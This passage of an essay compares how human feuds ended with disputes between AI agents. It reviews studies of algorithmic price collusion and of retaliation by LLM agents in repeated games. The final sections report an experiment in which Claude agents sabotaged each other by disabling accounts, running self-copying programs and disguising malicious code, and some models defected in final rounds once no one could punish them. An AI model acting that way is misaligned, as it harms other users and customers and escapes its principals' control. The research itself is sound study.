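In *The Peace in the Feud*, the anthropologist Max Gluckman (1955) uses the Nuer to explain why feuds end. He argues that customs first divide people and then reunite them. Nuer must marry outside their lineage, so a man's sisters, in-laws and mother's family may live among the people his lineage is fighting. These relatives lose something whichever side wins, so they press for a settlement.

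Among the Nuer, the two sides of a feud could not eat together or use a dish the other side had used, even in the home of someone unconnected with the killing. Men ate in every household of their village, so a feud between two families disrupted everyone's meals and gave the whole village a reason to end it. Families in distant sections rarely ate together anyway, so they could leave a feud unsettled for years.

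These ties seem to have shortened feuds without preventing quarrels. Evans-Pritchard thought that neighbouring villages felt more hostility towards each other than tribes did, and that people in frequent contact had more opportunities for dispute. *Tribal Boundaries and Border Wars* (Johnson, 2009) supports the idea that such ties matter. Kinship ties grew between the Nuer and the neighbouring Dinka after the Nuer conquered Dinka land in the nineteenth century, and some Nuer groups became closer to Dinka groups than to more distant Nuer, although other writers describe the two peoples as constant enemies.

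Firms have such ties too. If the shipping firm delivers the retailer's goods, a long quarrel over the queue hurts both. But the tie restrains their agents only if the agents have information about it and instructions to take it into account.

### Arbitration in medieval Iceland

From about 930 until the 1260s, Iceland had detailed laws and regular courts but no king, army or police, so someone who won a lawsuit had to enforce the judgment himself. In *Bloodtaking and Peacemaking* (1990), the legal historian William Ian Miller describes how Icelanders often turned to arbitration instead, in which the two sides agreed to accept the ruling of people they had chosen. Neighbours and relatives who feared being drawn into the fighting pushed the two sides to arbitrate.

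Arbitrators could look at the whole quarrel, while a lawsuit usually concerned one act. In *Eyrbyggja saga*, they match the deaths and wounds on one side against those on the other and order payment for the difference. This avoids having to decide who started the quarrel. Arbitrators could also send a man abroad for a few years, which kept him away from people who wanted to kill him.

*Njal's Saga* describes a settlement that failed at the last moment. Njal's sons have killed a chieftain named Hoskuld. The arbitrators award his kin 600 ounces of silver, three times the usual compensation, and are so anxious for peace that they offer to pay half themselves. When the silver has been collected, Njal adds a silk cloak to the pile. Flosi, who leads Hoskuld's side, asks who gave the cloak. Nobody answers, and he suspects mockery. After an exchange of insults, he refuses the money. He later burns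 Njal's house with the family inside.

The saga's author wrote more than 250 years after these events, so the dialogue shows what Icelanders of the author's time thought could wreck a settlement, not what anyone said. The cloak was probably a goodwill gesture, but it was not part of the agreed payment and nobody explained it. Agents that settle a dispute should transfer exactly what they agreed and label it clearly.

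Arbitration in medieval Iceland depended on a rough balance of power. By the early thirteenth century, a few families had taken over most of the chieftaincies, and they had less need to accept arbitrators' rulings. Their feuds grew into civil war, and the Icelanders accepted the Norwegian king's rule between 1262 and 1264.

### Fixed prices for injuries

Many societies reduced the need for bargaining by fixing the price of each injury in advance. The oldest surviving English law code, which King Æthelberht of Kent issued around 600, is mostly a list of such prices. Killing an ordinary free man cost 100 shillings, a sum later called his wergild, or "man-price". An eye or a foot cost 50, a thumb 20, an ear 12, a big toe 10 and a thumbnail 3. The killer owed 20 shillings at the open grave and the whole sum within forty days. If he fled the country, his kin owed half.

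The list leaves much less to argue about, since the two sides need only agree on the injury and who caused it. It could work for accidents too, because the victim is owed the same whether or not the harm was deliberate. A computing service could easily publish a similar list for cancelled jobs.

No court records survive from Æthelberht's Kent to show whether people paid the listed compensation. The Nuer also had a list, with ten cattle for a broken leg, ten for an eye and two for a girl's broken teeth. Evans-Pritchard never recorded anyone receiving such a payment except from a government court. Nuer told him that a victim would be paid if his kinsmen were strong enough to retaliate, so the threat of revenge enforced the payments.

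A rich person can also treat a fixed penalty as a fee. The Roman writer Aulus Gellius tells of a man named Lucius Veratius, who amused himself by slapping free men in the face. A slave followed him with a purse and paid each victim 25 small coins, the penalty set by a law several centuries old. According to the story, Roman magistrates then abandoned the fixed sum and appointed people to assess each case. A fixed penalty for cancelling jobs would fail in the same way if the jobs became more valuable, or if the victim's loss was far above average. Raising the penalty for each repeat offence would help.

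Prices also rose with the victim's rank. In Æthelberht's code, killing a member of the half-free class cost 80, 60 or 40 shillings, depending on their grade. Pricing by rank makes it cheapest to harm the people least able to defend themselves.

### Truces and sanctuary

Most settlements began with a truce. In the customary law of northern Albania, which the priest Shtjefën Gjeçov wrote down in the early twentieth century, *besa* means both a pledge of honour and a truce based on one. The victim's family could grant the killer a 24-hour truce, during which he was expected to attend the victim's funeral. The village could then ask for a thirty-day truce, which gave go-betweens time to negotiate.

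Third parties guaranteed many of these promises. Anyone who killed a man under someone else's protection also wronged the protector, who then had a duty to avenge the dead man. This made a truce harder to break, but it could also bring another family into the feud.

Christopher Boehm, an anthropologist who worked in Montenegro in the 1960s, reconstructed older feuds there in *Blood Revenge* (1984). Go-betweens arranged truces, often several in a row. A court of respected men chosen by both sides then counted the deaths and wounds and set the payment. At the settlement ceremony, the killer approached the victim's family in a humble posture with the murder weapon hanging from his neck, and the families might become godparents to each other's children. Boehm argues that Montenegrins saw feuds as something to manage, and openly discussed how the next killing would hurt them.

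Two sides can agree to a truce without agreeing on who is to blame, which is useful when neither is sure what happened. But a truce only postpones the problem. After communism collapsed in Albania, feuds revived, and some men spent years inside their homes because custom protected them only there.

Agents could pause more easily than feuding families could. If two agents wait ten minutes before retaliating for any harm, someone at one of their firms may notice the dispute after one or two cancellations instead of hundreds. The pause must also stop the original harm, or an aggressor could keep cancelling jobs while its victim waits.

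### Mass forgiveness in Kosovo

In 1990, students and former political prisoners in Kosovo began visiting feuding Albanian families and asking them to forgive. Anton Çetta, a retired folklore scholar, became the campaign's best-known leader. Families announced their forgiveness in public, in the name of the people, the youth and the flag, and generally took no compensation. More than 100,000 people came to one gathering on 1 May 1990. The usual estimates are that the campaign had ended roughly a thousand feuds by 1992.

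The timing helps explain this. Serbia had taken away most of Kosovo's autonomy in 1989, and Kosovo's Albanians saw themselves as a people under threat. A family could therefore present forgiveness as a sacrifice for the nation rather than a sign of weakness. Families may also have worried less about their reputations because they saw hundreds of others forgiving too.

This success depended on circumstances that nobody could arrange on purpose. Evans-Pritchard saw something similar among the Nuer, who temporarily put aside quarrels within a section when it fought another section. The campaign's figures come largely from participants. Revenge killings also returned in some places after the war of 1998–99. For agents, the useful part is the coordination. A platform could ask all its users to drop their outstanding grievances at the same moment, so that no agent has to go first.

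### Courts and compensation among the Enga

The best numbers come from the Enga, a people of the Papua New Guinea highlands. *Toward peace* (Wiessner and Pupu, 2012) uses data on 501 recent wars and 129 customary court sessions. These wars were armed fights between clans, which usually had 350 to 1,000 members. The wars killed 4,816 people between 1991 and 2010, about 1 percent of the population, according to the University of Utah's *How Tribal Courts Can End War* (2012).

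| Period | Average deaths per war |
|---|---|
| Before colonial rule | 3.7 |
| 1991–95 | 19 |
| 1996–2000 | 17 |
| 2001–05 | 10 |
| 2006–10 | 5 |

The sharp rise followed the arrival of guns. The Enga fought with bows and arrows until 1990, when young men began using shotguns and semi-automatic rifles. Clans also hired mercenaries, known as "Rambos", and ambushes replaced pitched battles.

The later fall came as village courts regained control. The state had authorised these courts in 1974, and in 1982 it added a branch to settle wars through arbitration by local magistrates. The magistrates arranged ceasefires and compensation, usually in pigs. Wars with one to five deaths rose from 23 percent of all wars in 1991–95 to 74 percent in 2006–10. At first the courts made wars shorter but did not reduce their number, which kept rising until about 2009.

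The courts could not have done this alone, because they had existed throughout the worst years. When one elder tried to stop a fight in the old way, young men with powerful rifles told him that his day was over. Polly Wiessner, who has studied the Enga since 1985, says that people returned to the courts once war had exhausted them economically, and that Christianity gave them another justification for peace. Wiessner and Pupu's figures are not enough to separate these causes.

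Wiessner later analysed 333 Enga village court cases about assault, marriage, land and property. In these cases, the courts never called the police or recommended jail, and the community helped the wrongdoer pay compensation, as University of Utah's *Restorative justice preferred among the Enga* reports. With the community's help, someone who causes one accident can afford to put it right. Repeat offenders did not get this help, according to *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, so someone who keeps causing harm eventually pays alone.

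*Are some cultures more mind-minded* also suggests that compensation without assigning blame may be the best way to restore peace when intent is hard to establish and both people are valued members of the same group. This would suit many disputes between agents, where a failure caused by a full disk can look like an attack. But the 333 cases show how the Enga settle lesser harms. *When marital institutions break down* explains that village courts have no authority over murder, rape or arson, and the wars went through the separate branch.

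The peace did not last. Wiessner and Pupu had warned in 2012 that a growing number of discontented young people could bring renewed fighting, and that clan members might stop paying for relatives they barely knew. In February 2024, fighting in Enga's Wapenamanda district killed dozens of people, and PINA's *More than 60 bodies recovered from PNG* (2024) called on the government to act. *Does extreme rainfall trigger tribal violence in PNG?* (O'Regan, 2026) reports that after a landslide three months later, tribal violence was severe enough to restrict aid to survivors. In June 2026, after more killings in the Enga town of Laiagam, the authorities again urged two communities to stay calm and leave the matter to the law, according to *Enga PPC says the law will take its course following killings* (Jimal, 2026).

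### Groups that police their own members

In 1996 the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin published a model of how two ethnic groups can keep peace without a state. Members of the groups meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma. People know how members of their own group have behaved but can't tell members of the other group apart, so someone cheated by an outsider knows only which group the cheater belongs to.

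Cooperation between groups can survive through fear of a spiral or through in-group policing. In the first case, all cooperation between the groups stops if anyone cheats a member of the other group. Everyone expects this, so nobody cheats. In the second, the victim's group ignores the offence and trusts the offender's group, which knows who did it, to punish its own member.

Collective retaliation and punishing only the offender both work well if nobody makes mistakes, but a mistake does far more damage under collective retaliation. Suppose two firms have 50 agents each, every agent deals with one from the other firm each round, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of defecting by accident. In about 9.5 percent of rounds, at least one of the hundred agents will defect. If every accidental defection stops cooperation between the firms for ten rounds, they will spend about half their time in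 conflict. If each firm instead punishes only the agent that defected, also for ten rounds, each agent will spend about 1 percent of its time under punishment. While one agent is being punished, the other 99 can carry on as usual.

In-group policing also leaves the question of guilt to the people best able to answer it. The shipping firm can read its own agents' logs, while the retailer may see only that a job stopped. False accusations also do less harm, because the accused agent's firm checks them before punishing anyone.

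An English law from the 940s encouraged a killer's relatives to abandon him. King Edmund ruled that they were safe from revenge if they did so and gave him no food or shelter. Under the older rule of group liability, they could be attacked whatever they did, so they might as well have defended him.

The weak point is that the retailer has to hold back and trust the shipping firm to punish its own agents, without seeing whether it has. A firm that profits from its agents' aggression has little reason to punish them. Fear of a spiral may therefore still be needed as a backup when a firm repeatedly fails to control its agents. In the model, punishment works because group members need one another's cooperation. AI agents may not need this, but a firm can take away an agent's permissions or shut it down.

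### Comparisons across societies, and the role of states

Showing how common feuds were, or what made them likely, requires comparing many societies. Keith and Charlotte Otterbein compared fifty in 1965 and found that feuding was more common where related men lived close together and could act as a group. This fits Gluckman's argument, since men who live only among their own kin have fewer ties to the other side. Central government was associated with less feuding mainly in societies that were also fighting wars with outsiders, perhaps because their rulers then had more reason to stop fights at home.

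Karen Paige Ericksen and Heather Horton used a larger worldwide sample in 1992 and found that revenge by kin groups was accepted in somewhat more than half of the societies they could classify. Both studies depend on what earlier observers chose to write down. Neighbouring societies also often copy one another, so the samples contain fewer independent cases than they seem to.

Third parties also seem to mediate more readily than they punish. *Norm violations and punishments across human societies* reports Manvir Singh and Zachary Garfield's study of 444 offences among the Mentawai, a farming people in Indonesia. Singh and Garfield found no evidence that third parties punished offenders, but third parties often mediated. A third party who punishes someone may become the next target, as in the laboratory games with counter-punishment.

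A strong state largely avoids this problem, because few people can retaliate against it. By the time Evans-Pritchard studied the Nuer, fear of government intervention had made large fights between their villages less common, and armed Australian administrators kept peace among the Enga from the 1950s. But the Nuer peace came after the government bombed and machine-gunned cattle camps in military operations, and Enga warfare returned a few years before independence in 1975. A platform owner that can suspend any agent has similar power over its users, with far less violence, but not over agents on other platforms.

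### How far to trust this record

Historical sources are a poor guide to how often each method worked. People remember ceremonies of reconciliation, and saga writers preferred spectacular failures. Quarrels that people quietly dropped left few traces, and so did feuds in which one side fled or died out. Nobody can tell from these sources what share of Icelandic arbitrations succeeded or how many truces ended in a killing. The Enga figures are much better because they cover hundreds of wars, including those that went badly, but there was no similar group without village courts for comparison.

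Settlements may also have looked fairer than they were. Evans-Pritchard says a member of a strong Nuer lineage had a better chance of redress than a member of a weak one. If a weak family took a low payment and kept quiet, most accounts would count the settlement as a success. The same could happen between agents when a large firm offers a small one a token payment and the small firm is too weak to refuse. A lack of retaliation is therefore not enough to show that a remedy worked.

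### What carries over to software agents

Some of these methods depended on family, honour or the risk of death, and others need only a shared rule and someone to apply it.

| Method | What it relied on among people | Whether agents could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Go-between who lets a side yield | Honour, respect for the go-between | Partly: agents feel no shame, but their principals may want to look firm |
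| Relatives on both sides | Kinship and marriage | Only if agents have instructions to protect business ties |
| Arbitration | A balance of power, pressure from neighbours | Yes, if both principals agree to it in advance |
| Fixed prices | The threat of revenge, or a court | Yes, if someone holds a deposit or can collect |
| Truce | A pledge of honour, guarantors | Yes: the platform can enforce a pause |
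| Help with payment | Loyalty to kin | Yes: a principal or an insurer can pay |
| In-group policing | Inside knowledge, dependence on the group | Yes: a firm can read its own agents' logs and restrict them |

AI agents have no dead relatives to avenge, and a replacement agent need not inherit its predecessor's grudges. Compensation should also settle more of their disputes, because a firm that has lost a day's deliveries can usually calculate the loss, whereas a Nuer family could feel that cattle were no substitute for a life.

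But agents also lack one of the main reasons people had to end feuds. The Enga went back to their courts when they were worn out, and the Nuer often settled because they couldn't bear to live beside an enemy. An agent doesn't get tired of cancelling jobs, and its principal may not notice the damage for hours, so someone would have to set a rule or a budget beforehand to limit how long agents retaliate.

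## Repeated games played by learning algorithms and language models

Some learning algorithms stop retaliating without being given a rule or a budget for retaliation. The best-known examples are pricing programs that economists let compete in simulated markets. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) found that two such programs learn to keep prices high, punish a price cut, and then return to high prices.

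### Programs that punish a price cut and then stop

In these simulations, two firms selling similar products set their prices simultaneously in each period. If they met only once, each would charge about 1.47, while a cartel would charge about 1.93. Each firm can gain in the short run by undercutting the other, so a high price corresponds to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and a low price to defection.

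Both firms use Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices the firms could have charged last period and a column for every price it could charge now. With 15 possible prices, that makes 225 rows and 15 columns. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit that will follow from charging that price in that situation. After every period the program updates one cell:

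new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this period + δ × best estimate for the next situation).

Here α sets how fast the program learns (0.15 in the main simulations), and δ sets how much weight it gives to future rewards (0.95). The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate. It also tries random prices, very often at the start and almost never by the end.

Because each row includes the rival's last price, a program can learn to respond to a price cut without anyone telling it to. After hundreds of thousands of periods, the two programs earned about 85 percent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have.

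Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program responded by cutting its own price about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54. Prices usually returned to their old level after five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases and typically cost the program that made it 3 to 4 percent of its long-run profit.

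None of the programs learned to punish forever. Calvano and colleagues explain that random experiments kept producing price cuts during training, so programs that punished permanently would have become stuck punishing. If this is right, agents can learn to end their retaliation by training where errors are frequent, but have no occasion to learn this when their training partners never make mistakes.

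### When weak demand looks like cheating

The same team later put Q-learning programs into Green and Porter's cartel model, where firms can't see each other's output. In *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2021), the programs started price wars after weak demand as well as after cheating, as the theory requires.

These programs remembered only the last price, so they couldn't track how long a punishment had lasted. Instead, each response was a little weaker than the one before. After a low price, both firms raised their output, but not by enough to push the price down as far again. The price therefore recovered slightly, the next response was weaker, and the conflict gradually ended. In the finger-pressing experiment, by contrast, the responses grew stronger.

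Hidden output reduced the programs' extra profit by about 9 percentage points, after allowing for the effect of variable demand. When demand varied more, the reduction was about 17 points. Both firms still saw the same price, so monitoring was public.

### Doubts about the punishment

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market and found the same pattern. When they forced one program to cut its price, its rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and 98 percent of pairs returned to their old prices. They then froze the programs to stop further learning and looked for evidence that the rival's response was a punishment.

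When one program was forced to raise its price, its rival's price also fell in 960 pairs, even though a price increase harms only the program that makes it. In 914 pairs, every combination of prices eventually led back to the same outcome, so prices would have recovered from any disturbance. Although a one-period price cut rarely raised profit, the best possible deviation raised it by 17.5 percent on average. The programs kept prices high because they had never found this deviation, not because their rivals' responses made it unprofitable.

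Calvano and colleagues had argued that the programs were punishing deviations, because after a small forced price cut both programs cut their prices further before recovering, which they thought a mechanical return to rest would not explain. The newer tests are stronger because they cover every possible deviation, not just one-period price cuts. Other learning methods may still produce real deterrence. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, studied a more modern kind of algorithm and found that learned punishments made one-period deviations unprofitable in 36 percent of simulations. The Q-learning program in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) converged on punishing a deviation for exactly one period.

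For two firms' agents, the most important result is that cooperation falls sharply when agents meet partners they did not train with. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired frozen programs from different training runs. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the cartel price, the average fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Programs that had trained together could recover from a disturbance, but they lost this ability with new partners. When Calzolari and colleagues let re-matched programs go on learning, their extra profit dropped from 75 to about 40 percent of a cartel's and then climbed past 60 percent within a few thousand periods. Agents that keep learning can therefore restore cooperation, but their principals lose profit in the meantime.

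### Who pays for the peace

High prices can keep the peace between firms, but they harm customers. In the market that Calzolari and colleagues simulated, two competing firms would together sell 200 units at a price of 100 on average, while a perfect cartel would sell 150 units at 150. The cartel would add 2,500 to the firms' combined profit each period and cost their customers 8,750, counting both the higher price and the purchases customers give up. The programs obtained about three quarters of the extra profit.

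Competition law has trouble with this because, as Calvano and colleagues point out, it usually targets explicit agreements, and these programs never communicated.

Language models can reach a similar arrangement. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), agents built on Google's Gemini Pro bid for shares of a network's capacity, which is much like competing for a shared queue. Each agent received a share proportional to its bid. In one two-agent example, competing agents would each bid 0.5 and gain a net 0.5. If both bid 0.1 instead, they would get the same shares and each gain 0.9, while the network's income would fall from 1 to 0.2. The agents moved towards low bids, and one kept its bid at 0.1 although the other had bid 0.2.

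The prompt had encouraged this behavior with an explanation that lower bids would benefit everyone and an instruction to punish an opponent who exploited them. Yao and colleagues inferred from the agents' reasoning and moves how much weight they gave to the joint outcome. That weight fell almost to zero as soon as an opponent deviated.

A platform that judged its agents only by how rarely they retaliate would count a cartel as a success. It should also track prices, waiting times and the share of capacity that goes to customers outside the cartel. Open logs help agents tell an accident from an attack, but they also help cartel members monitor each other.

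### Language models that write whole strategies

Most research on language models and retaliation uses the prisoner's dilemma. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) asked models to write a complete strategy in words before the game, then had a model turn it into code. A principal can read and test such a strategy before letting an agent use it.

ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of 2024, each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three prompts. The default prompt described the game directly. The "prose" prompt disguised it as a situation such as a trade negotiation, and the "refine" prompt asked the model to criticise and rewrite its first attempt.

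The strategies then competed in a simulated population. Each player had one of the three attitudes and drew a random strategy with that attitude for each match. After all the players had met, the simulation copied one, favouring high scorers, and the copy replaced a player picked at random. This was repeated until all the players had the same attitude.

The cooperative and neutral strategies mostly resembled tit-for-tat, and without noise they cooperated with each other almost all the time. Willis and colleagues also ran matches in which each move had a 10 percent chance of flipping. With the default prompt, the average score between two cooperative strategies fell from 3.00 to 2.62 points a round for ChatGPT-4o, and from 2.99 to 2.07 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At this error rate, two tit-for-tat players would average 2.25, and two players who forgive a third of defections would average 2.74.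 Claude's cooperative strategies did worse under noise than tit-for-tat, which suggests that many of them punished for longer than one round.

### How noise helped aggressive strategies

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the study in May 2026 with four newer models. Matches again lasted 1,000 rounds, with no noise or with 10 percent of moves flipped. Each population had 12 players, and each condition had 500 evolutionary runs. Balanced populations began with four players of each attitude, and the others began with eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral players. The table shows the percentage of runs with the default prompt that ended with only aggressive players.

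| Model | Balanced, no noise | Balanced, noise | Aggressive majority, no noise | Aggressive majority, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 24 | 12 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 20 | 24 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 31 | 36 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 | 14 | 22 | 52 |
| If scores made no difference | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |

Noise raised the aggressive share in every row, but all the figures for noisy populations are still below the last row, so aggression didn't become an advantage. Noise removed much of the advantage that cooperative and neutral strategies had. Without noise, those strategies earned about 3 points a round from each other, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies earned only 1 point from each other. With noise, accidental defections set off retaliation among the cooperative players, so they gained less from playing each other.

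With the other two prompts, some Gemini populations went past the last row. Gemini 2.5 Flash with the prose prompt reached 77 percent starting from an aggressive majority.

Asking a model to refine its strategy could do as much harm as noise. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the refine prompt raised the aggressive share in balanced, noise-free populations from 2 to 23 percent. Its rewritten aggressive strategies earned 91 percent as much as its cooperative ones, up from 61 percent before the rewrite. Telling a firm's agent to think harder about winning may therefore not make it more peaceful.

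Under noise, the share of runs won by cooperative strategies fell by about 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged over the three prompts, and by 13 points for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Zúñiga Bolívar calls this comparison inconclusive. The newer model's smaller drop may not be progress, because the earlier study probably used only 100 runs per condition and a difference of this size could easily be chance.

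The study also doesn't show why the companies' models differ. Each model turned its own strategies into code, so a difference in programming skill could look like a difference in temperament. The two Google models also differed a good deal from each other. All the results come from a single set of 75 strategies for each model and prompt. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that a later study by Willis's team, with hundreds of agents and a different form of selection, found that newer models led to worse outcomes for the group.

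### Choosing one move at a time

Other researchers have models choose each move during the game, which is closer to how an agent on a shared queue would act. The early results are now mainly of historical interest. In a 2025 study, Elif Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 never cooperated again after the other player defected once, but became more forgiving when told that the other player could make mistakes. Nicoló Fontana and colleagues found that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 rarely retaliated against opponents who defected less than about 30 percent of the time. The models in the two studies behaved in nearly opposite ways, although they came out within about a year of each other.

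The largest recent comparison, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), tested 25 models on 38 games, including several versions of the prisoner's dilemma and other games about cooperation, most of them ten rounds long. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated in these games, depending on the opponent's previous move.

| Model | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
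|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

Even the more cooperative models forgave very little. But in Fudenberg and colleagues' noisy games, people did not retaliate after about two thirds of first defections when cooperation was valuable enough.

Such rates can be used to estimate how often two copies of a model would cooperate in a long game. If each copy cooperates with probability r after the other cooperates and s after the other defects, each will eventually cooperate in s/(1 − r + s) of rounds. That is 38 percent with Claude Opus 4.6's rates and 2 percent with Gemini 3 Flash's. If Opus forgave a third of defections, with r unchanged, its figure would be 82 percent. These are rough estimates, because the newest models in the study played each combination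 of game and opponent only once, and their opponents were fixed strategies, some of which always defect, so an agent has no reason to forgive them.

Some models also changed their behaviour near the end of the game. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 but never in round 10, the final round, when nobody could punish it any more. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57 percent of final rounds.

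When a firm updates its agent's model, the agent may cooperate much more or much less often. In OpenAI's small models, the cooperation rate fell from 50 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano. In Google's Flash models, it rose from 8 to 57 percent.

Studies disagree about which company's models are the most aggressive. Zúñiga Bolívar found Gemini aggressive and OpenAI's models cooperative, and reports that a 2025 study by Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros found the same in evolutionary tournaments. In Affonso's games, OpenAI's small GPT-5 models hardly ever cooperated, while the Gemini 3 models often did. The studies used different models, and a model that writes a tit-for-tat program when asked for a cooperative strategy might still defect when choosing its next move.

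*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) pits language models against 240 classic strategies and describes the models as both generous and quick to retaliate. Its comparison with people adds little, because only ten people played and the paper contradicts itself on whether people or models adapt faster.

### How a model talks itself into retaliation

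Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, studied the reasoning that a small open model with 14 billion parameters wrote for each move. The model played 250 games of 30 rounds against five simple strategies and saw only the ten most recent rounds. Das and Dube divided its reasoning into sentences and, after each one, measured how likely the model was to name each type of opponent and to choose each move.

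The model usually inferred its opponent's strategy before choosing a move. Against tit-for-tat, its final inference was wrong in almost half the rounds. In 95 percent of those rounds, it had considered the right answer earlier in its reasoning and then dropped it. As mutual defections accumulated, it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a player that always defects, so it kept defecting. It also became more confident as the game went on, whether or not it was right.

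Part of the problem is that after ten rounds of mutual defection, tit-for-tat and constant defection look the same. To tell them apart, an agent has to cooperate for two rounds, because thinking longer about the record won't help. With the usual payoffs, the agent loses 2 points by doing this against a constant defector. Against tit-for-tat, it restores cooperation and gains 2 extra points in every later round. An agent stuck in a long dispute could be instructed to try this from time to time.

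The games had no noise, so the model's trouble with tit-for-tat began with its own defections. Larger models may judge their opponents better, but this experiment can't show whether they do.

### How much the wording matters

The results for any one model depend heavily on how researchers write the prompt. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with 30 runs per condition. They changed one detail of the prompt at a time. The persona, always a strategic player who wants a high score, was described in a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. The instructions presented the game neutrally, in moral terms or in terms of risk. The history of earlier moves appeared as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics. The next table gives the largest change in the cooperation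 rate, in percentage points.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Framing of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Format of the history | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

GPT-5.2 cooperated 98 percent of the time when its persona was written as a paragraph and 23 percent when it was written as a bulleted list. The format of the history mattered much less, and its effect was statistically reliable only for GPT-5.2.

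For three of the four models, a change of persona shifted cooperation more when the model played a copy of itself than when it played fixed opponents. DeepSeek was the exception. The change moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75 points against a copy and by an average of 27 points against fixed opponents. When two copies play each other, a slightly more suspicious player provokes a defection, and its partner defects in return.

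These findings weaken the comparisons between companies. The gap between the most and least cooperative of Affonso's 25 models is 70 points, which is less than the effect of a bulleted list on GPT-5.2. Affonso had planned to vary the cover stories, goals and personalities in the prompts but did not do so on a large scale. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), by the same team as the audit, argues that the stronger a study's claim, the more robustness checks it needs. By that standard, the experiments show that language models can fall into mutual retaliation, but they don't establish how often a given model will do so in use. A firm would have to test its agent with the exact instructions it plans to use, and test it again after any change.

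### Errors that only one side sees

None of the studies cited here separates perception errors from execution errors. In the tournaments run by Willis and colleagues and by Zúñiga Bolívar, noise changes the move itself, and both players see the result. In the pricing model with hidden output, firms can draw wrong conclusions about each other from a low price, but they both see the same price. No agent in these experiments faced an opponent whose record of events differed from its own, the situation in which contrition fails.

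Nor do the games test attribution errors properly, since most have only two players.

Researchers could easily test perception errors directly by running the same match twice with the same error rate, flipping the moves themselves in one version and only the opponent's record of them in the other.

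## Simulated conflicts in which agents can sabotage or attack

In a prisoner's dilemma, every defection does the same harm, so retaliation can continue but can't escalate. Agents on a real system have more choices. They can cancel one job or forty, lock a rival out, apologise, or leave behind a program that keeps doing damage. In August 2026, Anthropic described an experiment that gave agents such choices.

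### Three agents rewriting one program

Three copies of the same Claude model each had their own computer and access to a shared fourth computer, which held a Python program. Each copy had instructions to rewrite that program in a different language. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 of these four-hour episodes with each model it tested.

The instructions were incompatible because the shared program could end up in only one language. When one agent installed its version, it replaced the others' work. Agents built on every model soon decided that the others were obstructing them on purpose, even though a different request from another user would have explained what happened.

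The agents then began to sabotage each other, and they became more aggressive over time. Some disabled the others' accounts. Others wrote programs that repeatedly found and shut down their rivals' work, or that copied themselves, and some disguised malicious code as another agent's. An agent that cancels jobs one at a time can stop at any moment, but one that has left a program running has to remove it before the harm stops. Until then, the victim has no way of knowing that the agent wants peace.

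Some of this sabotage may not have been retaliation. Because the agents' goals conflicted, an agent could have gained by disabling a peaceful rival. Anthropic calls the outcome a "turf war", and its results don't separate sabotage that responded to earlier harm from sabotage that aimed only to stop a rival from interfering.

### Four endings

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended.

| Ending | What the agents did |
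|---|---|
| Force | One agent took away the others' access |
| Passivity | All but one agent stopped taking part |
| Truce | All the agents agreed to stand down or to settle the matter some other way |
| Unsettled | The agents were still in conflict after four hours |

With Mythos 5, one of the most capable models in the experiment, 98 percent of episodes (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce. Most episodes with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

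The 98 percent figure describes only how the episodes ended, not the damage done before then. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and a related model, Mythos Preview, one agent won by locking the others out, then undid the lockout and joined a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models don't necessarily coordinate better and can use force sooner. On the shared queue, a one-hour lockout could make the shipping firm miss a day's deliveries, even if the agent apologized afterward.

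Passivity is also a poor result for most of the principals, because the agent that refuses to give up gets its way. Agents that learned from such episodes would conclude that persistence works.

### How the agents reached a truce

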